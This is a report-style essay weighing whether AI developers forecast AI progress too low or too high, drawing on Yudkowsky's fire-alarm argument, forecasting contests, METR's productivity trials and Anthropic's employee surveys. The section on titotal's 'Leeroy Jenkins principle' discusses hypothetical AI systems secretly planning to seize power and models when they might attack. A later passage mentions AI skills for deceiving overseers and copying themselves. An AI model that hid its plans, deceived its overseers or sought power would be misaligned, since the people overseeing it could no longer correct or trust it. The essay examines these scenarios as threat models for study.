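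Interests can also lead people to play AI down. In late 2024, Sutskever said that AI companies were running out of data for pretraining. *AI hype machine*, by jsr6720, quotes an essay in which Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that he may have said so because he had to convince investors that SSI could compete with much richer companies. A founder with less money than his rivals gains if investors believe that money will not decide the race. Ng says that he strongly favours open-source AI, which strict regulation could harm. He also concedes that any particular person's motives are hard to guess, so he usually prefers to argue about policies on their merits.

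### Who joins an AI company

People who expect powerful AI have more reason to work on it than people who do not. Palladium's *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* (2025) traces this expectation to academics and online groups who debated the danger of superintelligent machines before anyone could build a capable model. It argues that these people inspired the founding of OpenAI and other leading AI companies by spreading the belief that such machines were possible and supremely powerful. On this account, the belief came before the evidence that developers now cite for it.

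A made-up example shows how large the effect could be. Suppose 100 of 1,000 computer scientists expect AGI within five years, and AI companies hire 45% of those 100 but only 5% of the other 900. The companies then employ 45 people who expect AGI soon and 45 who do not. Half their staff hold a view that only a tenth of the profession shares, even though working there has changed nobody's mind.

Safety teams probably attract worried people even more strongly. The Week reports that Evan Hubinger, a senior scientist at Anthropic, put the chance that AI will kill everyone within a decade above 10%. Marcus Williams, a safety researcher at OpenAI, put the risk at 70% without regulation or a coordinated slowdown. Their field attracts people who already take the danger seriously, so their estimates are weak evidence of what an average engineer would conclude from the same systems. Newport, in *Superintelligence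 is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, published during the same controversy, flatly denied that Anthropic or OpenAI could build superintelligent AI.

Selection can explain why developers expect more from AI than other people do, but it does not easily explain why the same developers raise their estimates. Hinton, for example, changed his mind after a decade at Google. Researchers could test for such changes by questioning the same employees before and after they use a new model. Comparing a company's staff in two different years would not be enough, because rapid hiring can make the staff more alarmed on average even if no employee changes their mind.

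The people who expected powerful AI may also have joined early because they had understood something. In a passage quoted by a reader on AI Snake Oil, the earlier name of their newsletter, Narayanan and Kapoor argue against deferring to insiders because, they say, academia has just as much AI expertise as industry. But insiders also have information that outsiders lack. In September 2026, according to Axios, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model, more powerful than any it sold, had produced a proof for one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. Before the announcement, even an academic with as much AI expertise as anyone at OpenAI could not have taken that result into account.

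### What builders see

Narayanan thinks technology leaders go wrong partly by relying on charts. In July 2026 he told the political scientist Yascha Mounk, in *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*, that many of them predict the end of human labour because "numbers are going up on the charts". Those charts leave out most of what has to happen before a capability changes how people work. *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, by Cotra and Narayanan, discusses one obstacle. The makers of a self-driving car or a travel-booking agent have to deploy it in real conditions to find the failures it can learn from, which takes time, and people may not want to be guinea pigs.

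Adoption figures support the view that developers overrate their systems. In February 2026, Faster, Please!'s *AI anxiety* reported that fewer than one in five US business establishments used AI, and noted that owners took decades to redesign factories around electricity. Developers who expect changes across the economy within a year or two are predicting faster change than earlier technologies brought. Low adoption does not show that the systems are weak, however, since a business may ignore a tool that would help it.

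Andrej Karpathy helped found OpenAI and then spent five years leading the vision team for Tesla's driver-assistance system. In October 2025, he told Dwarkesh Patel that AGI was about a decade away because agents still lacked basic abilities such as learning continually from experience. He described reliability as a "march of nines," in which each step, from 90% to 99% and then to 99.9%, takes about as much work as reaching 90% did. Self-driving cars gave impressive demonstrations many years before the public could ride in them, so someone who had watched only the demonstrations would have expected the product far too soon.

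But Karpathy came to think better of AI as he kept using it. In October 2025 he had found coding agents of little help on his own software. By January 2026 he wrote that he had gone within weeks from writing most of his code by hand to having agents write most of it, even though they still made the subtle conceptual errors of a hasty junior programmer. This doesn't contradict his ten-year estimate for AGI, since a good coding agent is far from AGI. It also resembles what Sutskever predicted, because an experienced builder treated the systems differently once they got better at real work, even though they still made errors.

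Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, told staff in July 2026 that agents had advanced more slowly than he had expected. The remark carries some weight because a company that spends heavily on AI has little reason to understate AI's progress to its own employees. But he was talking about the pace of progress, and someone disappointed by the pace can still underrate what the systems can already do.

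Executives and investors are further from daily use of AI than engineers are. OpenAI's researchers delegate their daily work to agents and see a large share of it fail, so they know more about the failures than most customers do. But their experience misleads them about other kinds of work. They use AI mainly for software, where a computer can run the result and show whether it works, and they may expect the same help in a court or a hospital ward, where answers are harder to check. Even in software, daily use doesn't guarantee an accurate estimate of how much AI helps. In a trial that METR ran in 2025, experienced programmers believed that AI had made them faster when it had slowed them down.

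## The case that growing power will not raise the alarm in time

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of very capable AI, worries that people will not become alarmed in time. In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), he argued that no advance short of artificial general intelligence (AGI) itself would convince everyone that AGI was near and that they could act on that belief without looking foolish.

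Yudkowsky agrees with Sutskever that mistakes make AI feel weak to its builders. He observed that heads of AI laboratories often wrote that AGI was decades away because they saw in their own work how much common sense AI systems lacked. Sutskever expects that impression to change early enough to make companies cautious, but Yudkowsky expects it to last almost until AGI arrives.

His reason is that companies pay engineers to do what is still hard. By his rough estimate, one computer-science graduate in 2017 could do in a week anything the whole field could do with neural networks in 2012. Engineers on leading projects still found their work difficult, because they had moved on to harder problems. Anyone who waits for the work to feel easy before worrying will therefore wait too long.

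### The room filling with smoke

In Yudkowsky's account, smoke coming from under a door is better evidence of a fire than a fire alarm is, since most alarms are false. But the alarm makes it common knowledge that there is a reason to leave. Everyone knows it and knows that everyone else knows it, so nobody loses face by leaving.

He draws on an experiment in *Group Inhibition of Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, in which Latané and Darley (1968) let smoke into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. Of the students who sat alone, 75% reported the smoke, compared with 10% of those who sat with two actors who ignored it. When three real participants sat together, someone reported it in three of eight groups. If each participant had acted independently and been as likely to report it as a student alone, someone would have done so in 98% of groups (1 − 0.25³).

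Yudkowsky thinks the students hid their worry while they watched the others, who were hiding theirs. The students gave a different explanation. *Beyond fire alarms* (Katja Grace, 2021) quotes the original paper, in which those who had not reported the smoke said they had decided it was not a fire. Many took it for steam or vapour from the air conditioning, and two thought it was a "truth gas" meant to make them answer honestly. Almost all said they had paid little attention to the other people in the room. If they were right about their own thoughts, calm company had stopped them from becoming alarmed at all. An anonymous survey would find no hidden fear in developers affected in the same way.

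Nobody in the experiment was in danger, which limits what it can show about a catastrophe. Fischer, Greitemeyer and colleagues (2006), in *The unresponsive bystander*, pointed out that most bystander research had used emergencies without danger. According to doc.surf's *Bystander effect*, a 2011 meta-analysis found that the presence of others was most likely to inhibit people in such emergencies. Richard Philpot and colleagues studied real public conflicts caught on security cameras and found that help usually came. *Bystander Effect* says that each extra bystander made it more likely that somebody would step in, even if each person was less likely to. That is less comforting for AI, because one alarmed company cannot make its rivals stop, even though one bystander can be enough to help a victim.

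### Wilbur Wright and Enrico Fermi

Yudkowsky also argues from history that experts often think a breakthrough is decades away when it is a few years away, even when they are about to make it themselves. He writes that Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years off, two years before they flew. In 1939, Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, and three years later he oversaw the first one.

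The evidence for the Wright story is Wilbur's own memory. According to Business Jet Traveler's *5 Bad Past Predictions about Aviation*, he confessed in 1908 that he had told Orville in 1901 that "man would not fly for 50 years". By 1908 he had flown, which made his earlier despair a better story. He may have remembered it correctly, but the quotation is not a forecast recorded at the time.

*Wilbur Wright to Octave Chanute*, a letter from January 1908, is better evidence of how Wright judged progress. He wrote that he still expected it to take at least five years for anyone else to solve the problem of flight independently. That same month, Henri Farman flew a circuit of more than a kilometre in France. Whether this refuted Wright is debatable, because the brothers had already flown much further. But Wright also recalled that French aviators had predicted two years earlier that they would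 surpass the brothers within three months. This complicates the lesson, because leading people in the field made predictions that were too early as well as too late.

Fermi's 90% is consistent with a story the physicist Leo Szilard later told, in which Fermi called a chain reaction a remote possibility and, when asked what he meant, said ten per cent. Their colleague Isidor Rabi replied that ten per cent is not remote if it means we may die of it. Yudkowsky adds that a year later Fermi thought useful nuclear power would be fifty years away if it was possible at all, but Yudkowsky admits he has no citation for this, so it should carry little weight.

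Szilard's conduct counts against the idea that nobody acts without a fire alarm. He knew what Fermi knew, took the danger seriously at once, and helped write Albert Einstein's letter warning President Roosevelt about atomic bombs. But the United States responded by building the bomb, so early alarm set off the kind of race that people who fear AI now want to prevent.

Yudkowsky claims that not knowing how to do something feels the same two years before success as it does fifty years before. This doesn't require breakthroughs always to come early, so the errors in both directions weaken his case less than they seem to. He also grants that people inside the leading project can tell when they are close, as Fermi could in the last months before his reactor ran. If AI follows that pattern, a few developers will become alarmed shortly before everyone else has reason to, and will have little time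 to convince anyone.

### Why advances stop impressing people

In his June 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity*, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described how people get used to AI. Those who were amazed that it could write a beautiful paragraph soon wondered when it would write a beautiful novel. Wonders become routine, he wrote, and then people treat them as the minimum. Altman meant to reassure readers that people will adapt to enormous changes, but the same habit could keep people from becoming alarmed when their safety depends on it.

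Suppose people react to the gap between what AI can do and what they are used to, and that they close a quarter of this gap each month. If capability grows by one unit a month, the gap settles at four units, however capable AI becomes. Doubling the rate of progress would double the gap. On this model, steady progress causes no more alarm at the end than near the beginning, but a sudden jump or an acceleration can still frighten people. Nobody has measured how fast people get used to AI, but if METR is right that progress at Anthropic nearly doubled in speed after October 2025, Anthropic's staff should have been more impressed by 2026 than by earlier years, even without any new fear of AI's absolute power.

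People also tend to stop seeing a task as a sign of intelligence once a machine can do it. Yudkowsky thinks they are partly right, because nobody knows in advance how much intelligence a task needs, and the impressive tasks machines master first tend to be those that needed less than people thought. When IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, people learned something about AI, but also that a computer could play chess well with methods that work on little else. Yudkowsky was more impressed by AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind system that mastered the board game Go, because it used more general methods. But people could still say that Go had turned out to be easier than expected, and he saw no way to settle the argument.

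The excuse that the task was easy is weaker for the models of 2026 than it was for Deep Blue. Deep Blue only played chess, whereas a single kind of model now writes software, proves theorems and holds a conversation. Even if each of these tasks had its own shortcut, finding so many shortcuts would itself be a fairly general ability.

The hope that people will react once AI passes some visible threshold assumes that they agree on where the threshold is. Yudkowsky once asked a panel of famous AI researchers, most of whom had agreed that AGI was very far off, to name the least impressive thing they were confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two answered. One suggested unloading a dishwasher without breaking anything, and the other suggested scoring 80% or 90% on Winograd schemas, sentences in which it takes common sense to work out what a pronoun refers to. Within a few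 months, a system had scored about 70% on the schemas. Yudkowsky took the silence to mean that the panelists were confident about the distant future without having worked out how AI would progress.

A threshold is harder to agree on because AI has no single level of intelligence, like an IQ, that rises past a dog's, then a child's, then an adult's. It acquires abilities in an order that surprises people. In 2023, models could write essays and pass professional exams yet miscounted the letters in a word. An observer could call the same model brilliant or stupid depending on the task, so at no point would everyone have agreed that it had become too intelligent. Each surprising ability also seems normal by the time it arrives. Hollywood's writers went on strike in 2023 partly to stop studios from replacing them with AI, which would have sounded like science fiction five years earlier.

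Models that are good at one thing tend to be good at others, so a general level of ability may exist even if nobody has a satisfactory test for it. That would make AI easier to track but could also mean less warning. If the skills an AI needs to break into a computer, deceive its overseers and copy itself improve together, people may never see one of them cause trouble on its own before the combination becomes dangerous. Testing for particular dangerous abilities does not require a single scale of ability, but people still have to decide beforehand what they will do when a model passes one of these tests.

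*What is an "AGI fire alarm"?* suggests that an achievement such as a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad could work as an alarm if people agreed in advance that general human-level reasoning would soon follow. People never agreed on this, and when models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025, little changed.

### Frightened companies that carry on

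Alarm may also fail to change what companies do. Suppose a company believes that the risk of catastrophe is 5% if it builds superintelligent AI first and 15% if a careless rival does. If the two are evenly matched, staying in the race means a risk of 10%, and dropping out means 15%. The company stays in, even though a 10% risk frightens it. If it later decides that AI is twice as dangerous, the risks become 20% and 30%. Staying in then lowers the risk by 10 percentage points instead of 5, so the company has twice as strong a reason to do so.

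This calculation rests on the company's flattering assumption that it is the careful one. It also leaves out the danger that racing creates by cutting the time for safety work. In the original example, dropping out becomes the safer choice if the company's participation adds more than five percentage points to the risk. But a company unsure of these numbers will find it easy to choose ones that justify continuing.

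Both companies might be better off if both stopped, which is why Sutskever expects fear to make competitors cooperate out of self-interest. But each needs to know that the other has stopped, and rivals cannot easily see a private training run. The September 2026 appeals for the whole industry to slow down are what one would expect from frightened companies in this position, since none wants to slow down alone. The appeals do not show whether the companies would slow down if an agreement failed.

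### Concern without a fire alarm

Grace accepts that embarrassment makes people less cautious but denies that they need a fire alarm to overcome it. Real fire alarms often fail to overcome it. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, participants sitting with calm actors stayed in the room even when a fire alarm rang. In another filmed experiment, people who heard an alarm waited for instructions and left readily when someone in a vest told them to go. Most of this evidence is anecdotal, but it suggests that instructions from an authority get people out of buildings more reliably than shared knowledge of danger does.

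Without an authority, she argues, concern usually builds through conversation. One person asks whether anyone else can smell something, another says it might be smoke, and a third gets up to look. Each person makes it less embarrassing for the next to take the danger seriously. Concern about the ozone layer grew in roughly this way. A few scientists worried about certain chemicals and investigated them. After a 1976 report by the US National Academy of Sciences supported these scientists, several countries banned some uses of the chemicals. Concern about recombinant DNA, genetic material combined in the laboratory, likewise spread from a few biologists to the Asilomar conference on its risks, although other scientists objected throughout.

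These cases show that people can act on a danger while the evidence is still in dispute, but they are less helpful on whether people will act in time. Ozone loss was gradual, and a delay of some years did not make a remedy impossible. Grace herself says the process does not look "obviously up to the challenge" of AI. She also notes that concern can become a sign of political allegiance, as it did with climate change and Covid. People on one side then express their fears freely while people on the other are embarrassed to share them, and growing worry in one group does not spread to the other.

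Even a shock that nobody can dispute may leave people disagreeing about what to do. Grace gives the example of Hiroshima, whose bombing gave the whole world reason to take nuclear weapons seriously on the same day. Japan had still not surrendered three days later, when the United States bombed Nagasaki. She does not read too much into this, since surrendering is not as simple as leaving a building.

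Her most useful point for AI is that people build fire alarms. Someone decides in advance how much smoke should set one off, and others agree to leave when it rings. Because the rule is written before there is any smoke, the person writing it does not look frightened. A company or government could likewise specify in advance which test result will halt a training run. People would then not all need to become alarmed at the same moment, though whoever made the rule could still abandon it when the result arrived.

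### Mistakes as a source of warning

The blogger titotal (2024), in *The Leeroy Jenkins principle*, argues that AI's mistakes will raise the alarm. The title refers to a video-game player who charges at the enemy before his team is ready. If many AI systems secretly planned to seize power, the one that most underestimated how long it needed to prepare would attack first and probably fail, showing people that such attacks were possible.

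In a simple simulation, a thousand AI systems each need ten years to prepare an attack, and their estimates of that time average ten years with a standard deviation of two. The first attack typically comes after about 3.8 years. With ten systems, it comes after about seven and a half, which is still too early. If each system estimates independently and is as likely to guess too low as too high, the chance that none of *n* systems attacks early is (1/2)^*n*, or about one in a thousand for ten systems and one in eight for three.

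Independence between systems matters a great deal, because a thousand copies of one model would tend to make the same estimate and so give little more warning than one. Only a few companies build frontier models, and they train them on similar data. titotal treats successive versions as separate systems, which raises the number of chances for a premature attack. But early versions give no warning if they expect to need so much time that better versions will overtake them. In one simulation, the first systems needed a century and the last only a year, and a later, well-prepared system attacked first. There would also be no warning if AI went from harmless to overwhelmingly powerful in one step, which titotal considers very unlikely.

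Accidents and misuse do not require an AI with plans of its own. titotal imagines a military drone that mistakes paintball players for enemy soldiers, and criminals who attempt something ambitious because they believe exaggerated claims about their AI. This part of the argument is more convincing, because people already trust AI with work it cannot do. One lawyer, for example, filed a case with citations that ChatGPT invented.

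titotal also expects people to respond strongly, as they did to the September 11 attacks and the Chernobyl nuclear accident. Here Yudkowsky disagrees most directly. He proposes a "law of continued failure", under which an institution that has ignored obvious dangers will probably mishandle the next warning too, because whatever made it fail before is still there. The two positions predict different things after a small disaster. titotal grants that one feeble attack might lull people into thinking AI harmless but expects a series of stronger attacks to convince them. Yudkowsky expects them to find new reasons to wait.

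Errors can therefore delay alarm or hasten it, depending on what an AI system is doing when it errs. An agent that ruins a spreadsheet looks weak, but a similar mistake can make an agent with access to a hospital's computers look dangerous. Accidents can also become more common while AI becomes more reliable. If its error rate halves in a year but people give it ten times as much important work, it will make five times as many errors in that work, which could cause alarm before AI has become reliable.

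But an accident may alarm people about the wrong thing. A developer who sees it as a malfunction will try to make the system more reliable, and a more reliable system can do longer and more consequential work. Accidents may then become rarer, and people may worry less even as AI grows more powerful. titotal thinks the public will not care whether a death came from malice or a bug, but the company deciding what to fix probably will.

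### What 2026 counts for

One of Yudkowsky's predictions now looks wrong. He wrote that even when AGI needed only one last missing piece, prestigious heads of AI research groups would still be publishing articles against worrying about the end of the world. In September 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI supported slowing down. He did allow that, very shortly before AGI arrives, the signs might become blatant enough for people to admit that it could be ten years away. A defender could use this exception to save the prediction only by assuming that AGI is almost here, which is the point in dispute.

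Yudkowsky predicted more accurately how sceptics would behave. In 2017 he imagined them pointing out that no AI wrote computer-science papers or held a truly sensible conversation. AI can now do both, but people such as Newport still deny, on other grounds, that companies could build superintelligence. This continued disagreement fits Yudkowsky's view, as do governments that do little and companies that pause for a few weeks and then resume.

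The hacking incidents of 2026 fit titotal's argument better than Yudkowsky's or Sutskever's. If the incidents caused the caution that followed, then flawed AI alarmed people when its growing abilities had not. Yudkowsky could still be right that no advance in capability will serve as a fire alarm, but his wider conclusion that people will act too late would be weaker. He would have more trouble explaining caution that began before the incidents.

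He would have to concede more if agreement spread. *AI Fire Alarm Scenarios* defines a fire alarm as roughly anything that makes 90% of AI researchers sound more worried than Brian Christian, who wrote a popular book on AI safety. Such an event would clearly refute his view. So would an agreement between rivals to stop at a specified level of capability, if they kept to it when one of them could gain by cheating. A pause by one or two companies is much weaker evidence, and nobody can yet say whether it came in time because nobody knows how much time there is.

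## Whether people close to AI forecast it too low or too high

If developers underrate AI, as Sutskever claims, its progress should keep surprising them. The record since 2021 only partly supports him. Academics and professional forecasters have usually expected lower test scores than AI later achieved. Heads of AI companies have more often predicted faster progress than occurred, and programmers have believed that AI saved them time when it actually slowed them down. Ordinary employees of AI companies rarely publish forecasts with dates attached, and much of the evidence therefore comes from people who work near them.

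### Forecasts of test scores

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, launched a contest in which professional forecasters predicted how AI would score on four benchmarks, with $5,000 in prizes for each question. One benchmark was MATH, a set of mathematics competition problems that his group had compiled. The best model at the time solved 6.9% of them, and the forecasters expected 12.7% by the end of June 2022. The actual figure was 50.3%, according to *AI forecasting one year in* (Steinhardt, 2022). AI also scored about 68% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, against a forecast of 57.1%. The forecasters had thought both results very unlikely.

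The MATH result came out on the last day that counted, so the forecasters were partly unlucky. But bad timing cannot explain a second forecast, which Steinhardt bought from Samotsvety, a group with a strong forecasting record. The group gave AI only about a one-in-four chance of beating 50% by 2026, four years after the MATH result.

Steinhardt suspected that most researchers in his own field would have done worse. The contest's forecasters had expected more progress than he did, which surprised him, and he considered himself more optimistic than most of his colleagues. When his group first released MATH, at least one person told them it was pointless because the problems were so far beyond what models could do. Nobody had recorded researchers' predictions in advance, however, so his view of how they would have done is an impression. He also learned from the miss, and the following year's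 results for both MATH and MMLU fell near the middle of the ranges he had forecast.

One forecast in the contest, for adversarial CIFAR-10, was too high. This benchmark measures whether a program can still recognise pictures altered to fool it. The forecasters expected AI to become more robust than it did, though they had underrated its progress in mathematics. A single benchmark is weak evidence, but people whom AI's failures had made too pessimistic would be expected to make the opposite error.

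The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran in 2022, produced more evidence of underestimation. Its 169 participants were experts in various fields and "superforecasters", people with exceptional records at predicting world events. According to FRI's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, an outcome to which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. Across that result and three benchmarks, superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to what AI achieved, and experts 24.6%, so both groups were too low but the experts were closer.

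The participants expected cheaper green hydrogen and far more carbon capture than the world had by 2024, so they did not underrate technology in general. Those who predicted near-term events best were no more and no less worried about human extinction than the others. Someone can therefore badly underestimate how fast AI will improve without underestimating its danger, and predicting AI test scores accurately does not make a person's fears about AI more trustworthy.

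The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) has since set up a standing panel of AI scientists, people from industry, economists and superforecasters. Late in 2025 the panel's median expert predicted that the best model would solve 14% of the problems in LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a test of difficult programming, in 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. FRI's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. FRI concluded that the median expert was "substantially underestimating" progress. A reader commented that the test had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 solved five, while the four best earlier models had solved one each, and three different problems in total. The leap between models was therefore smaller than the scores suggest, but the forecast was still four years too slow.

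In April and May 2026, FRI asked the panel how long a task AI could complete at 80% success by the end of the year. The median expert answered 3.4 hours, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the general public 3. Three days before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview. The experts' forecast would be right only if progress nearly stopped for the rest of 2026.

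The panel's views also moved slightly, as would be expected if visible progress changes minds. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, 264 experts and superforecasters rated AI's likely importance by 2040 on a ten-point scale in mid-2025 and again nine months later. The experts' average rose by 0.20 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' by 0.39 to 7.89. Three quarters of participants stayed within a point of their earlier answer. The median expert still did not expect AGI until 2050, under a strict definition that requires AI to outperform nine in ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation.

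Forecasters who expected fast progress predicted test scores much more accurately. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes 421 people, mostly junior AI professionals, who made predictions for 2025. Half of them thought machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Their median forecast for the best score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, was 40%, and the actual best was 40.7%. Their forecasts were almost exactly right for a test of machine-learning research, too low for one of hacking skills and somewhat too high for one of software repairs. Within the group, though, those who expected human-level machines after 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected them sooner.

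Most of the underestimates probably came from a reluctance to project a steep trend forward. In FRI's tournament, individual forecasters failed to beat a simple program that extended existing trends. Benjamin Todd, a writer on FRI's panel, described two such mistakes of his own, neither of which had to do with watching AI fail. He had assumed that AI's faster progress since 2024 would partly slow down. He had also expected scores on a hard test to rise by a few points when they were about to double, because he had not appreciated that a rise from 2% to 4% can represent as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%.

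### Dates for large milestones

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most over the 18 months to October 2026. AI experts had underestimated it less, and company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. Events the leaders expected in six months took six to 18 months. Todd had argued in March 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, so these results support his earlier position, but he also judges most of his own early forecasts too slow.

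The largest error was in mathematics. Todd cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. Their median estimate for when AI would solve an unsolved problem of the kind that carries a Millennium Prize was about 2054. OpenAI announced a solution to one in September 2026, though mathematicians may need years to validate it. *2025 in AI predictions* records that the AI researcher Aidan McLau gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's models would solve a prize problem during 2025. If the proof holds, the survey's median estimate was about 28 years too late and McLau's deadline was about nine months too early.

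The best-known forecast by the head of an AI company is Dario Amodei's prediction in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) marks it as missed. Anthropic said in *When AI builds itself* (2026) that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company added to its software in May 2026, eight months after Amodei's later deadline. The share across the industry was presumably lower, since few companies have used AI as heavily. But Anthropic's share had been in the low single digits before February 2025, so a forecast of little change would have been much less accurate for Anthropic than Amodei's was.

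AI Forecast Ledger also marks as missed Sam Altman's prediction that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025 and Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of that year. All four misses it lists predicted faster progress than occurred. But the site picks the "loudest public predictions", and chief executives who expect modest progress seldom make loud predictions. These misses are weak evidence of what engineers at the same companies privately expected.

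*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, allows a more detailed comparison. It describes AI speeding up its own development until it surpasses people. Progress was at first slower than the scenario predicted, and Todd reports that through mid-2026 it had been 70% to 90% as fast. The AI Futures Project acknowledged that it had overestimated how much AI was helping researchers in early 2025. It had made that estimate before METR published a trial that cast doubt on such help. It judged that by late 2025 AI was helping about as much as it had originally estimated for the start of the year.

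In November 2026 the same group decided that it had become too cautious. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) says that if AI had sped up Anthropic's progress as much as METR estimated that month, the acceleration was five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of the group's forecasting model, the most aggressive version, had put the chance of an acceleration that large by November below 4%. Others who follow AI closely were surprised too. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's own team had not expected substantial acceleration and that the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times that year.

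These revisions depend heavily on one report whose evidence few people have seen. METR itself thought the true acceleration could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a sceptic who found the report "missing too much", and Ajeya Cotra of METR agreed that the debate urgently needed more and better evidence.

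In the same month Ramez Naam used OpenAI's and Google's data to argue that *AI 2027* had greatly overestimated how long a research task AI could complete. Both verdicts can be true, because AI can double the pace of a company's research while failing most long tasks, provided that people catch the failures with little effort. The scenario also underestimated how much the leading company would earn, putting it at $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion.

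### The programmers who thought AI had saved them time

METR's trial, published in July 2025, measured how much AI helped people who knew their work well. METR recruited 16 experienced programmers who maintained open-source projects, software whose code anyone can read and change. The programmers chose 246 real tasks from projects they had worked on for an average of about five years. For each task, METR decided at random whether the programmer could use AI. When AI was allowed, the programmers mostly used a code editor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, among the best models then available.

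Before starting, the programmers predicted that AI would cut their working time by 24%. Tasks instead took 19% longer with AI (95% interval 2% to 39%). After finishing, the programmers still believed that AI had saved them 20%. METR also asked outside experts to predict the result. Economists expected a time saving of 39% and machine-learning experts 38%. The machine-learning experts greatly overestimated AI here, although their field usually underestimates its test scores.

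Sixteen programmers working on code they knew well don't represent the whole profession, and newcomers to a project may gain more from AI. METR (2025) thought it safer to conclude that people are bad at estimating how much AI speeds them up than that AI slows programmers down. The conclusion about bad estimates has held up better. In February, METR (2026) published results from a follow-up that used newer models. Among programmers who had taken part in the first trial, AI cut the time for a task by an estimated 18%, with an interval from a 38% decrease to a 9% increase. Among new recruits, it cut the time by an estimated 4%, with an interval from a 15% decrease to a 9% increase. Neither result rules out that AI made no difference.

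METR nevertheless believes AI probably was speeding programmers up by late 2025 and that the trial missed much of the gain. Bowley (2026) explains in *METR's developer productivity research* that many programmers had come to rely on AI so heavily that they would not work without it, and the trial required them to do so for half of the tasks. For example, AI might halve the time for half of a programmer's tasks and make no difference to the rest. If the programmer offers METR only the tasks that AI doesn't speed up, because they would not mind doing those by hand, the trial will show no time saved.

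Their refusal also shows how much they had come to value AI, but not that they were right to. The programmers in the first trial had also wanted to use AI, and it slowed them down. METR's interviews and logs from that trial suggest that people can see many errors in AI's work and still value it. Participants rejected more than half of the code that AI wrote for them, yet thought it had saved them time.

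### How developers rate their own models

Anthropic publishes a system card, a report on a model's abilities and risks, with each major release. Because its models were near the maximum scores on its automatic tests of AI research, it began to rely on asking employees whether a model could replace a junior researcher. In the card for Claude Opus 4.5, in November 2025, none of 18 heavy users said it could. For Claude Opus 4.6, in February 2026, none of 16 thought it could even after three months of building better tools around it, although some first answered more favourably and changed their answers when Anthropic asked what they meant. For Claude Mythos Preview, in April, one of 18 said it already could, and four gave it an even chance of doing so within three months.

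The employees objected more to the model's judgment than to its knowledge. They said that Mythos Preview handled vague, week-long tasks poorly, had weak research taste and did not check its work well enough. This is the best evidence that mistakes lower developers' opinion of a model, since the employees used the models all day and had no product to sell to Anthropic. But their objections were reasonable, because a junior researcher who does not check results does the job poorly. Nobody has shown that these employees rated the models too low.

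Such small samples cannot show much change between models. If 15% of Anthropic's heavy users had believed that Opus 4.6 could do the job, a random group of 16 would have contained none of them about one time in 13. Anthropic also relied on the survey in a risk report. METR (2026) reviewed the report and concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk. It cited the sample size, the coarseness and framing of the questions, and the difficulty of getting accurate answers to such questions. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* added that the risk report relied substantially on evidence that Anthropic had not made public.

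The same employees thought the models helped them a great deal. The median user of Opus 4.5 in the survey reported being twice as productive with it, and the mean estimate was over three times. A reader in a discussion that wunan started on the forum LessWrong did not believe these figures, because the programmers in METR's trial had overestimated how much AI helped them. Employees' estimates still kept rising, and in October 2026 they reported a 12-fold gain.

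METR considered the October answers very weak evidence, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Employees had put little effort into answering the informal polls, and a company does not speed up as much as its individual employees do. Suppose AI makes half of a company's research work 12 times as fast, while the other half, such as waiting for experiments and deciding what to try, stays at its old speed. The research as a whole then goes 1/(0.5 + 0.5/12), or about 1.8, times as fast. A reader of an analysis by the METR researcher Thomas Kwa noted that even instant coding could at most double output if the other half of the work could not go faster. The employees' estimate of 12 times and METR's of about twice could therefore both be right, although the polls give little reason to trust the first.

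Anthropic's public reports, by contrast, gave estimates below METR's. Its August 2026 risk report described a significant speed-up from AI, but less than a doubling. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic expressed less certainty in the private version. The central estimate there was a factor just below two, which Anthropic thought more likely too high than too low, though it called a factor above two plausible. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR read both versions and judged that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration".

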